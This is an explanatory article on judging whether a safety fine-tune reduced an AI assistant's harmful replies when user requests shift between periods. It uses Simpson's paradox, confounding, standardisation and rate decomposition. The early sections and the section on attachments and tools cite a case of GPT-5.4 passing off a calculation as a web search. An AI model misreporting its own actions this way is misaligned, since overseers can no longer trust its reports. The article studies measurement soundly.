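# Did a safety fine-tune reduce harmful outputs? Comparing deployment periods when user requests have changed

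## How a change in requests can move a harm rate when the model has not changed

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT is a language model that replies to requests from the public. A small fraction of its replies break the rules of the company that runs it, for instance by encouraging a user's delusion or explaining how to make a poison. To reduce that fraction, the company can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of better behaviour. A safety fine-tune is one that aims to reduce harmful replies. The old model is the assistant before the safety fine-tune, and the new model is the assistant after it. The before period is the time when the old model was in use, and the after period is the time when the new model was in use.

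A natural way to check a safety fine-tune is to compare harm rates. A harm rate is the share of replies that break a fixed standard of content or behaviour. To measure it, a grader, either a person or another model, reads a sample of replies and labels each one as harmful or not. Harmful replies are rare, so it helps to count them per 100,000. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports rates in this form for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. One of them, using a browser tool as a calculator while presenting the action as a web search, appeared 35.2 times per 100,000 turns in GPT-5.4.

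A harm rate depends on the unit counted as well as the standard applied. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.03% of messages but 0.15% of weekly users. This fivefold gap comes only from what the company counted. Harm rates per reply and per user can differ in the same way.

Developers can also compare the two models on a test set, where both get the same questions. But OpenAI picks its test conversations because they are likely to draw bad replies, and it warns that error rates on them do not represent average traffic. To measure what the public received, a developer has to look at the public's conversations. OpenAI did this in October 2025, after retraining ChatGPT's default model to respond better to users in distress. It estimated that replies falling short of its standard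 had become 65% to 80% less frequent across several kinds of mental-health conversation.

Unlike the requests in a test set, those in live traffic change over time. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) lists a major product change, a new tool, a world event and the season among the reasons last month's conversations may not resemble next month's. The developer can also change which requests a model receives. Around the time of the mental-health update, OpenAI began routing sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. A model that starts receiving these conversations suddenly gets harder requests, and a harm rate computed for that model alone would rise even if it answered every type of request exactly as before.

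### Shares times rates

Sorting requests by severity shows how large this effect can be. Severity means how likely a request is to draw a harmful reply and how bad that reply would be. The sorting has to use the request alone, because if it used the reply, a safer model would make its own requests look milder. A stratum is a group of requests treated as alike, and the request mix is the share of traffic in each stratum during a period.

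The overall harm rate is then a weighted average,

$$H = \sum_s p_s \, r_s$$

where $p_s$ is the share of traffic in stratum $s$ and $r_s$ is the harm rate within that stratum. A safety fine-tune is supposed to lower the $r_s$. Everything that changes who uses the assistant, or what for, works on the $p_s$. The overall rate $H$ responds to both, and a developer who looks only at $H$ cannot tell which of them moved.

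Demographers use the same formula, with ages in place of severities, to calculate the crude death rate. Keiding and Clayton (2014), in *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies*, trace the objection to comparing such figures to January 1844. That month, the actuary Neison told the Statistical Society of London that comparing average ages at death could not rank districts by health, because no two districts had the same distribution of ages.

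The assistant and all numbers in this example are invented, and requests fall into three strata. Benign requests are for recipes or spreadsheet formulas. Borderline requests, such as a question about the maximum dose of a painkiller, may or may not be innocent. Severe requests include messages in which a user describes a plan to hurt himself. Harm rates are per 100,000 replies.

| Stratum | Share before | Harm rate before | Share × rate | Share after | Harm rate after | Share × rate |
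|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 95% | 10 | 9.5 | 92% | 8 | 7.4 |
| Borderline | 4% | 1,000 | 40.0 | 6% | 800 | 48.0 |
| Severe | 1% | 5,000 | 50.0 | 2% | 4,000 | 80.0 |
| All requests | 100% | | 99.5 | 100% | | 135.4 |

The fine-tune cut the harm rate by 20% in every stratum of requests, but the overall rate rose by 36%, from 99.5 to 135.4. A developer who saw only the overall rate might well withdraw the better model.

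Severe requests make up 1% of traffic in the before period but account for half of all harmful replies. Moving one more percentage point of traffic from benign to severe adds about 50 harmful replies per 100,000 under the old model. A fine-tune would then have to cut every stratum's rate by a third to keep the overall harm rate level.

Suppose the fine-tune changed nothing. The three rates stay at 10, 1,000 and 5,000, but requests in the after period are milder: 96.5% benign, 3% borderline and 0.5% severe. The overall rate is then 9.65 + 30 + 25, or 64.7 after rounding. A developer could credit this 35% fall to the fine-tune, even though it had no effect. Of the two mistakes, this one is probably more dangerous, because a developer has less reason to investigate a fall in harm than a rise.

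### How large the shifts are in practice

A severe share of 1% is high. OpenAI estimated that in October 2025, 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.05% showed signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Shifts are easier to miss when shares are this small. If a category grows from 0.05% to 0.1% of messages, a chart of overall usage looks the same, but the number of harmful replies from that category doubles even if its harm rate is unchanged. OpenAI cautioned that its estimates might change materially as its users' behaviour changed.

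Its reported reductions cover only replies within particular kinds of sensitive conversation, so a change in the share of ordinary traffic would not by itself affect them. But the rate within a stratum is still an average over finer types of request. "Challenging conversations related to mental health" could become more or less challenging from August to October, which would change the rate for that stratum even if the model stayed the same.

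Williams and colleagues come close to measuring the effect of requests alone. They had GPT-5.4 reply to conversations recorded while an earlier model, GPT-5.2, was in service, and then to conversations from GPT-5.4's own deployment. The model and test environment were the same both times, so any difference beyond chance had to come from the conversations. Across the 20 categories of misbehaviour, the two measured rates differed by at most a factor of about 2.5. Some of that may be chance, because several of the behaviours are very rare. The conversations also include earlier replies by the model then in service, so the comparison does not fully isolate users' requests. Even so, the measured rate in the worst-affected category changed by more than in the invented example, where the overall rate rises by a factor of 1.36 in one case and falls by a factor of 1.5 in the other.

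### Simpson's paradox

Statisticians call the reversal in the table Simpson's paradox. Udny Yule warned in 1903 of fallacies caused by "the mixing of distinct records", Edward Simpson analysed the problem in 1951, and Colin Blyth called it a paradox in 1972. Pearl (2013) points out in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox* that Yule and Simpson had both described associations that vanish when groups are merged, and that Cohen and Nagel in 1934, and then Blyth, drew attention to the full change of sign.

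A well-known medical case has almost the same structure as the assistant example, with severity as the hidden variable. Dai and Wang (2025), in *Simpson's Paradox with Any Given Number of Factors*, reproduce the figures for two kidney-stone treatments, each given to 350 patients. The first succeeded in 83% of cases and the second in 78%. But the second did better both among patients with small stones (93% to 87%) and among patients with large stones (73% to 69%). The first had the higher overall rate because most of its patients (270) had small stones, which are easier to treat, while most patients on the second (263) had large ones.

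Pearl shows that an action that raises the probability of an outcome in every subgroup must also raise it in the whole population, provided the action doesn't change the relative sizes of the subgroups. A model that is safer on every type of request must therefore be safer overall if the mix of requests stays the same. Between two deployment periods, the mix may change for any number of reasons, and if it does, this guarantee no longer holds.

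The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) explains that a reversal is also impossible when every subgroup rate on one side is lower than every subgroup rate on the other. Safety data almost never meet this condition. For the invented assistant, the new model would have to give fewer than 10 harmful replies per 100,000 severe requests, which was the old model's rate on benign ones, but it gives 4,000. When harm rates differ by a factor of 500 between types of request and the fine-tune changes each rate by a fifth, a shift in the mix of requests can easily outweigh the fine-tune's effect.

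Outright reversals may still be uncommon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites simulations that put their probability at no more than 3% in randomly generated tables, though it doubts how far such figures carry over to real data. But reversal is only the most visible thing a shifting mix can do. Tu, Gunnell and Gilthorpe (2008), in *Simpson's Paradox, Lord's Paradox, and Suppression Effects are the same phenomenon*, describe the general pattern as an association that a third variable can reverse, diminish or enhance. The invented assistant can supply every variety, starting each time from an overall rate of 99.5:

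| Mix in the after period (benign / borderline / severe) | True change in every stratum | Overall rate after | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% / 4% / 1% (unchanged) | −20% | 79.6 | −20% |
| 92% / 6% / 2% | −20% | 135.4 | +36% |
| 94.1% / 4.5% / 1.4% | −20% | 99.5 | none |
| 96.5% / 3% / 0.5% | −20% | 51.7 | −48% |
| 96.5% / 3% / 0.5% | none | 64.7 | −35% |

Only the first row gives the right answer. In the third, a shift of less than one percentage point out of the benign stratum hides the whole benefit of the fine-tune. In the fourth, a real improvement of 20% looks like one of 48%. That result doesn't look paradoxical, so nobody would have a reason to check it. The last row is an example of what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Yule's association paradox, in which the merged data show an association that is absent from every subgroup.

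An average can also hide harm when the mix of requests has not changed. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026), a study of how training a language model against one kind of bias affects other kinds, found no side effects when it pooled its test contexts. When it separated them, it found that answers in ambiguous contexts had become significantly worse with respect to physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability. The study cites Simpson's paradox, but the result looks more like harm in some contexts being hidden by an average over all of them, and stratifying the data addresses either problem.

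### Confounders

A confounder in this comparison is something that differs between the periods, affects the harm rate and was not caused by the fine-tune. Examples include a school holiday that removes homework questions from the traffic and a news story that brings in frightened people.

This working definition is close to the one epidemiologists traditionally used, a variable associated with both the exposure (here, which model gave the reply) and the outcome. VanderWeele and Shpitser (2013), in *On the definition of a confounder*, show that the traditional definition is too broad, because adjusting for some variables that satisfy it creates bias where there was none. Under their stricter definition, a variable is a confounder if it belongs to a set of variables that together remove the confounding, and no smaller subset of that set would remove it. They state this for variables fixed before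 the exposure, but add that the requirement can be relaxed to variables the exposure does not affect. Requests that arrive after the new model goes live can therefore be confounders, provided the fine-tune did not cause the change in requests.

Simpson recognised that whether to split a table depends on the causes behind the numbers, and Keiding and Clayton regard this as the subtler part of the 1951 paper. Simpson used the same table of numbers for two examples. In the first, the table records medical treatment, recovery and sex, and it should be split by sex because the treatment helps both men and women and the merged figures conceal this. In the second, the table describes a pack of cards that a baby has played with, dirtying the red cards and the court cards more than the rest. Splitting this table by cleanliness produces a spurious link between a card's colour and whether it is a court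 card, so the merged table is the sensible one. Likewise, a log of requests and replies is not enough to establish whether a heavier request mix is a confounder or arose partly because the fine-tune's refusals led users to rephrase their requests.

Splitting by severity doesn't necessarily settle the question either. Dai and Wang prove that for any number of additional factors, there are data in which the conclusion reverses with each added factor. Such data are contrived, but they show that finer strata don't necessarily bring the answer steadily closer to the truth.

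A developer can account for a change in the mix of requests in three ways. It can adjust the logged harm rates to estimate what each model's rate would have been on the same fixed mix. It can replay recorded conversations, removing the original replies and having both models answer the same messages. Or it can randomise which model answers each user while both are in service, so that neither gets harder requests except by chance.

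## Deciding which effect to estimate and which differences to adjust for

A developer has to decide which effect to estimate before adjusting, replaying or randomising anything. "Did the fine-tune reduce harm?" can mean how much harm the new model would have prevented on last quarter's requests, how much it prevents on today's, or whether people receive less harm overall once they have reacted to it. The answers can differ in size and even in sign, and they require different adjustments because a variable that distorts the estimate of one effect may be part of another effect.

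### Old requests, new requests or total harm

Take a single request. Let $Y_0$ equal 1 if the old model would give it a harmful reply and 0 if not, and let $Y_1$ be the same for the new model. Statisticians call these potential outcomes, because in live traffic only one model answers and the other value stays hypothetical. The fine-tune's effect on the old mix is

$$E[Y_1 - Y_0 \mid \text{before}]$$

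which is the average difference between the two models over the requests people sent in the before period. Its effect on the new mix, $E[Y_1 - Y_0 \mid \text{after}]$, is the same average over requests from the after period.

On the old mix of requests, the invented assistant's old model gave 99.5 harmful replies per 100,000 and the new model would have given 79.6, so the fine-tune prevents about 20. On the new mix, the old model would have given 169.2 and the new model gave 135.4, so the fine-tune prevents about 34. Both are reductions of 20%, but only because the fine-tune cut the rate in every stratum by the same fraction. If it had cut the rate in the severe stratum by 40% and left the other rates unchanged, the reduction would be 20.1% on the old mix and 23.6% on the new.

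The new mix of requests is probably the better basis for deciding whether to keep the new model in service, since it reflects what users now ask for. The old mix is suitable for checking whether the training had the effect the developer predicted from earlier data. The percentage reduction can differ between the two mixes, so it is hard to interpret unless the developer says which one was used.

To include users' reactions, we have to define the effect per user rather than per request. Let $N_0$ be the number of harmful replies a user would receive during the after period if the old model had stayed in service, and $N_1$ the number with the new model. The total effect is $E[N_1 - N_0]$. This comparison holds the users and the news fixed but lets the messages differ, because what people type next depends on the reply they just got. The number of harmful replies per user can therefore rise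 even if the new model answers every request more safely.

### What the comparison has to assume

The logs contain only $Y_0$ for the before period and only $Y_1$ for the after period. Estimating the missing outcomes requires assumptions. *Causal Inference* (2024), the textbook by Hernán and Robins, lists three of them as identifiability conditions: exchangeability, positivity and consistency.

Exchangeability means no unmeasured confounding. VanderWeele (2019), in *Principles of confounder selection*, writes it as $Y_a \perp A \mid C$, where $A$ is the exposure (here, which model answered) and $C$ is the set of variables the analyst adjusts for. Among requests with the same $C$, those sent to the old model and those sent to the new model would have drawn harmful replies at the same rate, whichever model answered them all. If severe requests are more explicit after the fine-tune than before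 it, the assumption fails for severe requests. VanderWeele warns that nobody can be certain it holds in observational data.

Consistency requires a well-defined intervention. NHS England's *Common Assumptions in Causal Inference Methodology* gives the example of a paracetamol study in which some participants take one dose a week and others take one a day, so "paracetamol" doesn't refer to a single treatment. "The new model" is similarly ambiguous if the developer patches it halfway through the after period. If a product change goes live on the same day as the model, the logs show only their combined effect.

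Positivity, or overlap, requires that every kind of request had some chance of reaching either model. A before-and-after comparison fails this condition for calendar date, because no request sent in March could reach a model released in April. A developer can therefore adjust for changes in requests over time, but not for the date itself. If a new feature brings in a new type of request, the logs contain no replies to it from the old model, and the estimated effect on the new mix of requests can't include that type unless the developer replays those requests through the old model.

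The comparison also needs a fourth assumption, that the model one user gets doesn't affect what happens to another user. People violate it when they post a working jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety rules. Statisticians disagree about how much this matters. *Epidemiologist Donna Spiegelman sez* (2026) summarises a talk in which Spiegelman argues that analysts can now model such spillovers fairly easily, so they seldom need to assume there are none. The post adds that separating spillovers from direct effects still depends on reasonable prior assumptions. When every user switches to the new model at once, spillovers among them are part of its total effect and need no correction. They complicate the comparison more when the two models run side by side.

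### How far requests drift

In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) measured how much requests vary in WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who shared their chats in return for free access to OpenAI's models. They used only the first message and reply from each of 479,000 English conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. They grouped these by time, place and type of user (how early people joined and how much they used the service), then compared 192 pairs of groups.

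They scored the similarity of two sets of text with MAUVE, which runs from 0 to 1 and is close to 1 when the sets are alike. Random samples from the whole collection scored 0.96 against each other. Sets from different user groups averaged 0.61, those from different times 0.54, and those from different places only 0.05.

Seegmiller and Preum also tested whether this affects a model's answers. They fine-tuned three small base models on each of 27 sets of requests, producing 81 models. Each model then answered requests from a different set, and GPT-4o compared its answers with those of a model trained on requests like the ones in the test. The model trained on other requests lost 44% of comparisons when the sets differed in time, 87% when they differed in user group and 88% when they differed in place.

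The result for time matters most for comparing deployment periods. The same models had a win rate of 37%, which is less dramatic than the other results. This may understate the problem because the rival model's training data also covered the earlier months and so partly overlapped with theirs. More importantly, GPT-4o judged the quality of answers rather than their harmfulness, and Seegmiller and Preum used a version of WildChat without its toxic conversations. Their study is good evidence that a request mix can change a lot within a year, but it can't show how the severe stratum changes.

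WildChat's users are also unusual. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) compared them with users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot and found that heavy users were greatly overrepresented in WildChat. They also found many near-identical prompts that looked program-generated. Requests to Copilot changed over time too. Between April and September 2024, simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% to 49.2% of its tasks, while more complex information gathering rose from 12.7% to 19.2%. In WildChat, information gathering fell by half over the period they studied. A developer therefore can't use a trend measured on another service to correct its own figures.

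### Which differences could matter

The severity and intent of requests deserve the most attention, since a small shift in severity can affect harmful outputs more than the fine-tune does. Intent is harder to observe because a nurse and a person planning an overdose can type the same question about painkillers. If the proportion of each changes between periods, what follows the first message in these conversations will change too.

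**Topic** can change within months. In its March report on how people use its Claude assistant, Anthropic (2026) found that coursework fell from 19% to 12% of Claude.ai conversations between November 2025 and February 2026, while personal use rose from 35% to 42%. It points to winter holidays and an influx of casual users as explanations. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that, over a longer period, messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70% of usage. Personal conversations include most of the medical and emotional ones, so such a shift could easily raise the rate of harmful outputs.

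**Language** matters if the developer trained or tested the new model mostly in English, since the improvement may be smaller in other languages. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people who mainly use a language other than English now make up over half of active users. **Country** overlaps with language but can matter separately, since a reply that offers an American crisis line may meet the standard in Ohio but not in Namibia. OpenAI reports the fastest relative growth in Africa and Asia.

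**Age group** affects both what people ask and what counts as a harmful answer. Dieting advice that is fine for a 40-year-old may not be fine for a teenager. According to Gizmodo's report on the ChatGPT usage study, people aged 18 to 25 sent 46% of messages, and the share of messages related to work rises with age. The study excluded minors, for whom a developer is likely to set the strictest standard. The age mix of users also changes over time. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) describes growth spreading across age groups in a single quarter.

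**New and returning users** behave differently, and new users may explain much of the drift in requests. Hicke and Tomlinson followed about 12,000 Copilot users and found that individuals changed very little. The population changed because later arrivals had different habits from the start. OpenAI's finding that ChatGPT users had tried twice as many kinds of task six months after signing up doesn't necessarily contradict this, because it is a running total, which can only go up. If habits are this stable, a developer can learn a lot by repeating the comparison among people who used the assistant in both periods. The result describes only those who stayed, so it leaves out anyone who left because of refusals.

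**Plan or product** can shift the mix of requests even when nobody changes what they ask. As programmers moved their work from Claude.ai to other Anthropic products, personal requests became a larger share of those left on Claude.ai. People also use the products differently. In its June edition, Anthropic (2026) reports that the median chat in which Claude writes a blog post or article takes 13 rounds of messages, while the median session for the same job in Claude Code, its programming tool, contains one human prompt.

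**Conversation length** affects which failures can appear. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026), a scripted user with suicidal thoughts declines the chatbot's suggestion to seek help up to ten times, stopping once a reply omits it. That failure cannot appear in a one-message conversation. In Hicke and Tomlinson's Copilot data, the number of user messages per conversation rose about 1.5-fold in six months. However, length is hard to adjust for because it also depends on the chatbot's replies.

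**Attachments and tools** allow new kinds of requests and new kinds of failures. GPT-5.4 could pass off a calculation as a web search only because it had a browser. Campaign Asia's *ChatGPT use is shifting from work to daily life, study finds* reports that multimedia requests rose from 2% to just over 7% of messages in a year, with a spike in April 2025 after OpenAI released new image generation.

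Jailbreak attempts probably come in waves, as people publish techniques and developers block them. If a wave falls in the period after the fine-tune, the new model will look worse than it is. But users may also make more attempts because the new model is stricter, and those extra attempts are a result of the fine-tune.

**Season** here includes the day of the week. Anthropic found that personal use of Claude rose from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, with more emotional support and medical questions. If the before period has five weekends and the after period has four, their mix of requests will differ, so it is better to compare whole weeks. Some peaks are very short. Tax questions, for example, reached eight times their usual level in mid-April and dropped sharply on the 16th.

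News events can change requests for a few days without warning. The logs don't record these events, but they affect the rate of harmful outputs largely by changing the topic and severity of requests, so adjusting for those two should account for most of the effect. A developer can also exclude those days and check whether the result holds.

### Changes that the fine-tune causes

Any of these differences may also be a consequence of the fine-tune, in which case adjusting for it removes part of the effect under study. VanderWeele gives the example of a study of whether exercise prevents heart disease. Body mass index is a confounder if heavier people exercise less, and also a mediator if exercise works partly by lowering weight. When researchers measure weight and exercise at the same time, they can't tell from the data which it is. VanderWeele suggests using a weight measurement taken well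 before the exercise measurement.

With an assistant, the most likely route is refusal. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, estimated how users react to refusals by comparing cases where the same model did and didn't refuse nearly identical prompts. The study covered 15 deployed models. For about half of those with precise estimates, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to engage again. The others showed no clear effect. One had a positive estimate, which Kireyev traced to persistent users retrying the request.

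Smaller studies show the same split. In *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Ammari and colleagues, some students rewrote a refused request and carried on, while one replied with an insult and left. Those refusals concerned ChatGPT's abilities rather than safety, so users may react differently to safety refusals. In *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), an interview study about mental-health conversations, one participant switched to Gemini after ChatGPT refused. Any harm that follows such a switch is recorded in another company's logs or not at all.

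When users retry after a refusal, the number of harmful replies can rise even if the rate per turn falls. In a hypothetical example, 100 users each send the old model one severe request, and 10 receive harmful replies. The new model halves the rate per turn, but refused users try again, so the same 100 people send 300 messages and receive 15 harmful replies.

| Harmful replies | Old model | New model | Change |
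|---|---|---|---|
| per 100 turns | 10 | 5 | −50% |
| per 100 conversations, if users retry in the same conversation | 10 | 15 | +50% |
| per 100 conversations, if every retry opens a new one | 10 | 5 | −50% |
| per 100 users | 10 | 15 | +50% |

The number of harmful replies per user is the number of turns per user multiplied by the harm rate per turn. The fine-tune halved the harm rate per turn but tripled the turns per user, so harmful replies per user rose by 50%. The number of harmful replies per conversation is a poor measure here because it depends on whether people click "new chat".

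Another option is to measure the share of users who receive at least one harmful reply. If everyone sends three messages, the 15 harmful replies could fall on as few as 5 people or as many as 15, so this share could halve or rise by half. This measure suits harms like instructions for a poison, where the first harmful reply does most of the damage. Encouragement of a delusion probably does more damage with repetition, so the number of harmful replies per user is a better measure there. The rate per turn is still worth reporting as a description of the model, but it can't show that users are safer.

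Adjusting for the severity of each turn would hide the increase in harm. Suppose the assistant also handles 9,900 harmless turns in each period. The crude harm rate rises from 100 to 147 per 100,000 turns, and severe turns grow from 1% to 2.9% of traffic. Reweighting the later period to the earlier mix of severity gives a rate of 50 per 100,000, so the fine-tune appears to halve harm. But this adjustment removes the effect of the extra severe turns, which the new model's refusals caused.

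Adjusting for the severity of later messages would also mean comparing different kinds of users. A severe third message to the new model often comes from someone who has already been refused twice, while one to the old model is more likely to come from someone whose conversation gradually became darker.

The safer method is to sort conversations by their first message and count every harmful reply that follows. If people retry in new conversations, even the first message may be a reaction to an earlier refusal. The developer should then sort returning users by what they asked before the new model went live. New users have no such history, so the developer has to sort them by the first message they ever sent, although the new model's reputation may have influenced who signed up.

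### Rated and flagged conversations

Developers often study only the conversations that users rated or a filter flagged, because these are easy to find and often contain problems. But ratings and flags depend on both the request and the reply. Statisticians call such a shared effect a collider, and selecting conversations by it can make the models appear to differ when they don't, or hide a real difference.

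Suppose the old and new models each give 1,000 replies, of which 20 are harmful, so the fine-tune has not changed the harm rate. Users of the old model rate 10 of the harmful replies and 90 of the harmless ones, so 10% of the rated replies are harmful. The new model refuses more, and annoyed users rate another 100 harmless replies. The harm rate among rated replies drops to 5%.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that some requests are more likely to get feedback than others. In two public sets of logs, messages that led to praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. When the researchers read the messages, they saw that users tended to praise a model for not refusing an inappropriate request, and some used praise to coax it into harmful tasks. The resulting distortion may be modest, since refusals made up less than 3% of replies and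 were about equally common whatever the feedback. Still, it is a reason for caution about any trend in user-feedback data, including the one Anthropic publishes.

A variable recorded before exposure to the new model can also be a collider. Suppose a login failure during the before period led thousands of ordinary users to contact customer support, while in the after period mostly distressed users did. If the developer adjusts for "contacted support", it compares ordinary users under the old model with mostly distressed users under the new one, even though the unadjusted comparison might have been fair. VanderWeele uses this structure to show why adjusting for everything recorded before the exposure is a bad rule.

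### Choosing the variables

A causal diagram, which has an arrow from each cause to its effect, can show these cases together. Calendar time has an arrow to the model, because the release date determines which model answers. It also has arrows to season, news and the user base, which affect users' first messages, which in turn affect whether replies are harmful. This second path creates an association between the model and harm that is not an effect of the model. Adjusting for the first message blocks the path, provided the strata capture the features of that message that affect whether the reply is harmful.

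The fine-tune can affect harm through two other paths. The model's reply can cause harm, and a refusal can change the user's later messages, which can also lead to harm. The total effect includes both paths, so the analysis must not adjust for the reply, the refusal or the later messages. The request and the reply also both affect whether a conversation is rated or flagged, so the developer should not limit the analysis to rated or flagged conversations.

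For people who can't draw the whole causal diagram, VanderWeele proposes adjusting for every variable that causes the exposure, the outcome or both, except those that affect the outcome only through the exposure. The rule also includes proxies for unmeasured common causes of the two. An automatic procedure can't replace this reasoning. One popular method keeps any variable that changes the estimate by more than 10%. In the retry example, adjusting for severity on later turns changes the estimated effect from an increase to a halving, so this method would keep that variable even though it should be left out.

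For the total effect of a safety fine-tune, a developer can take each candidate variable through these questions in order:

1. **Could the new model have changed it?** If so, don't adjust for it. Later messages, conversation length, ratings and flags all fail here. Use a value from before the user met the new model, or the first message if there is none.
2. **Does it affect harm, apart from deciding which model answers?** If so, go to question 4. A random batch number that set the day each account switched does not, and adjusting for it can amplify whatever confounding remains.
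3. **If it has no effect of its own, does it stand in for an unmeasured cause of harm that changed between the periods?** Time of day might stand in for distress. Adjusting for such a variable usually reduces bias, though not always. If it stands in for nothing of the kind, leave it out.
4. **Do its values occur in both periods?** If so, adjust for it. If some occur in only one, limit the logged comparison to the shared values and say which requests that leaves out.
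5. **Is the answer to question 1 still in doubt?** Then run the analysis with and without the variable and publish both results, with the assumption behind each.

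## Adjusting the logged rates for the request mix

Once a developer has chosen which features of a request to adjust for, the simplest adjustment is to report the harm rate for each stratum separately. In the running example, those rates alone show that the fine-tune helped, even though the overall rate rose.

The developer should also report the number of graded replies behind each rate. Suppose graders label 100,000 randomly chosen replies from each period. In the before period, only 1,000 of those replies answer severe requests, and about 50 of them are harmful. The 95,000 replies to benign requests include only about 10 harmful ones, so the benign rate has the largest relative uncertainty of the three, even though it is based on the most replies. Graders don't have to sample the strata in proportion to traffic. If the developer automatically sorts its full logs by severity, it can calculate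 each stratum's share from those logs and have graders read a much larger fraction of the replies to severe requests. This makes the severe rate, which is the most important, more precise with little extra grading.

Separate rates stop being enough when some rise and others fall, or when a manager or regulator wants a single figure.

### Standardising to one mix

Direct standardisation applies both models' rates to the same mix of requests. The developer picks a mix with shares $q_s$ and calculates

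$$H_m(q) = \sum_s q_s \, r_{ms}$$

for each model $m$, where $r_{ms}$ is that model's harm rate in stratum $s$. For the running example, this produces the four harm rates already given, per 100,000 replies:

| | On the old mix | On the new mix |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 99.5 | 169.2 |
| New model | 79.6 | 135.4 |
| Change | −20% | −20% |

The raw comparison, from 99.5 to 135.4, runs diagonally across the table and changes both the model and the request mix, while a comparison within a column changes only the model. The 169.2 figure does not come from the logs, so it depends on the exchangeability assumption.

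When the rates change less evenly, the overall rate can rise in one column and fall in the other. Suppose the fine-tune cut the severe rate from 5,000 to 4,000, left the borderline rate at 1,000 and, as a side effect, raised the benign rate from 10 to 25. The overall rate would rise from 99.5 to 103.8 (4%) on last quarter's mix but fall from 169.2 to 163.0 (4%) on today's. Both results are correct, so a developer that publishes only one can choose whether the fine-tune appears to have helped.

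When the after period has too few graded replies to give a rate for each stratum, the developer can use indirect standardisation. Applying the old model's stratum rates to the new mix gives an expected rate of 169.2. The developer then divides the observed overall rate by the expected rate, which gives 135.4 / 169.2 = 0.80. Epidemiologists call this a standardised mortality ratio when the outcome is death. Each ratio depends on the mix of its own period, so a developer can't use these ratios to rank three successive fine-tunes. For a series of releases, it is better to fix one reference mix, such as the past year's average, and use direct standardisation throughout.

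### Splitting the change into a rate effect and a mix effect

Standardisation compares the models, but it doesn't explain why the overall rate rose by 35.9 per 100,000, and that rise may be the only figure colleagues have seen. Evelyn Kitagawa, a sociologist and demographer at the University of Chicago, published a method for this in 1955. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, set out her formula, which weights each change in a rate by the average of the two shares and each change in a share by the average of the two rates. With 0 for the before period and 1 for the after period, it is

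$$H_1 - H_0 = \underbrace{\sum_s \frac{p_{0s}+p_{1s}}{2}\,(r_{1s}-r_{0s})}_{\text{rate effect}} + \underbrace{\sum_s \frac{r_{0s}+r_{1s}}{2}\,(p_{1s}-p_{0s})}_{\text{mix effect}}$$

| Stratum | Average share | Change in rate | Rate effect | Average rate | Change in share (points) | Mix effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 93.5% | −2 | −1.9 | 9 | −3 | −0.3 |
| Borderline | 5% | −200 | −10.0 | 900 | +2 | +18.0 |
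| Severe | 1.5% | −1,000 | −15.0 | 4,500 | +1 | +45.0 |
| All requests | | | −26.9 | | | +62.7 |

The overall figure rose by 35.9. The heavier mix added 62.7 and the lower rates subtracted 26.9, with the 0.1 discrepancy due to rounding. Severe requests account for more than half of each effect, although they never exceed 2% of traffic.

Kitagawa's three-component version measures the rate effect on the old mix (−19.9) and the mix effect at the old rates (+69.7), which leaves an interaction of −13.9. The interaction arises because the fine-tune prevents more harm per 100,000 replies when more of the requests are severe. The two-component formula splits the interaction equally between the rate and mix effects. The three-component version is arguably more informative for a safety team, because −19.9 is the change the fine-tune would have produced if the request mix had stayed the same.

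In 1973 the economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder, working separately, used a similar method to study wage gaps between groups. They used regression to split each gap into a part due to workers' characteristics and a part due to differences in how pay depends on those characteristics. A developer can split a change in the harm rate the same way by fitting a regression for each period that predicts harm from features of the request. The mix effect is what economists call the explained part, and the rate effect is the unexplained part.

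Oaxaca and Sierminska prove that Kitagawa's method and the regression method give identical results when the outcome is binary, the predictors are mutually exclusive categories, and the analyst fits an ordinary linear regression and uses the same reference weights. Outputs labeled harmful or not harmful and sorted into severity strata meet the conditions on the data. The regression method can also handle continuous features such as message length. Kitagawa's method needs only each stratum's share of requests and rate of harmful outputs, so a company could publish these in one small table and let outsiders check its decomposition without releasing any conversations.

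The two methods can also be combined. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), which compares periods before and after the arrival of GPT, applies Kitagawa's method to cells defined by occupation, industry and seniority. It then uses an Oaxaca-Blinder regression to see which dimensions, such as location or remote work, account for the change in composition. A developer could use Kitagawa's formula for its main figures and a regression to see whether topic, language or subscription plan accounts for the mix effect.

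A feature of requests can strongly predict harm without explaining any of the change in the harm rate. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates*, a manual that extends these methods to any number of factors and populations, illustrates this with poverty and race. Race may help predict whether a person is poor, but if the racial composition of the population barely changes between two years, it can't account for much of a change in the poverty rate. Similarly, if the assistant performs badly in one language but that language's share of traffic is constant, the language mix can't account for a change in the harm rate.

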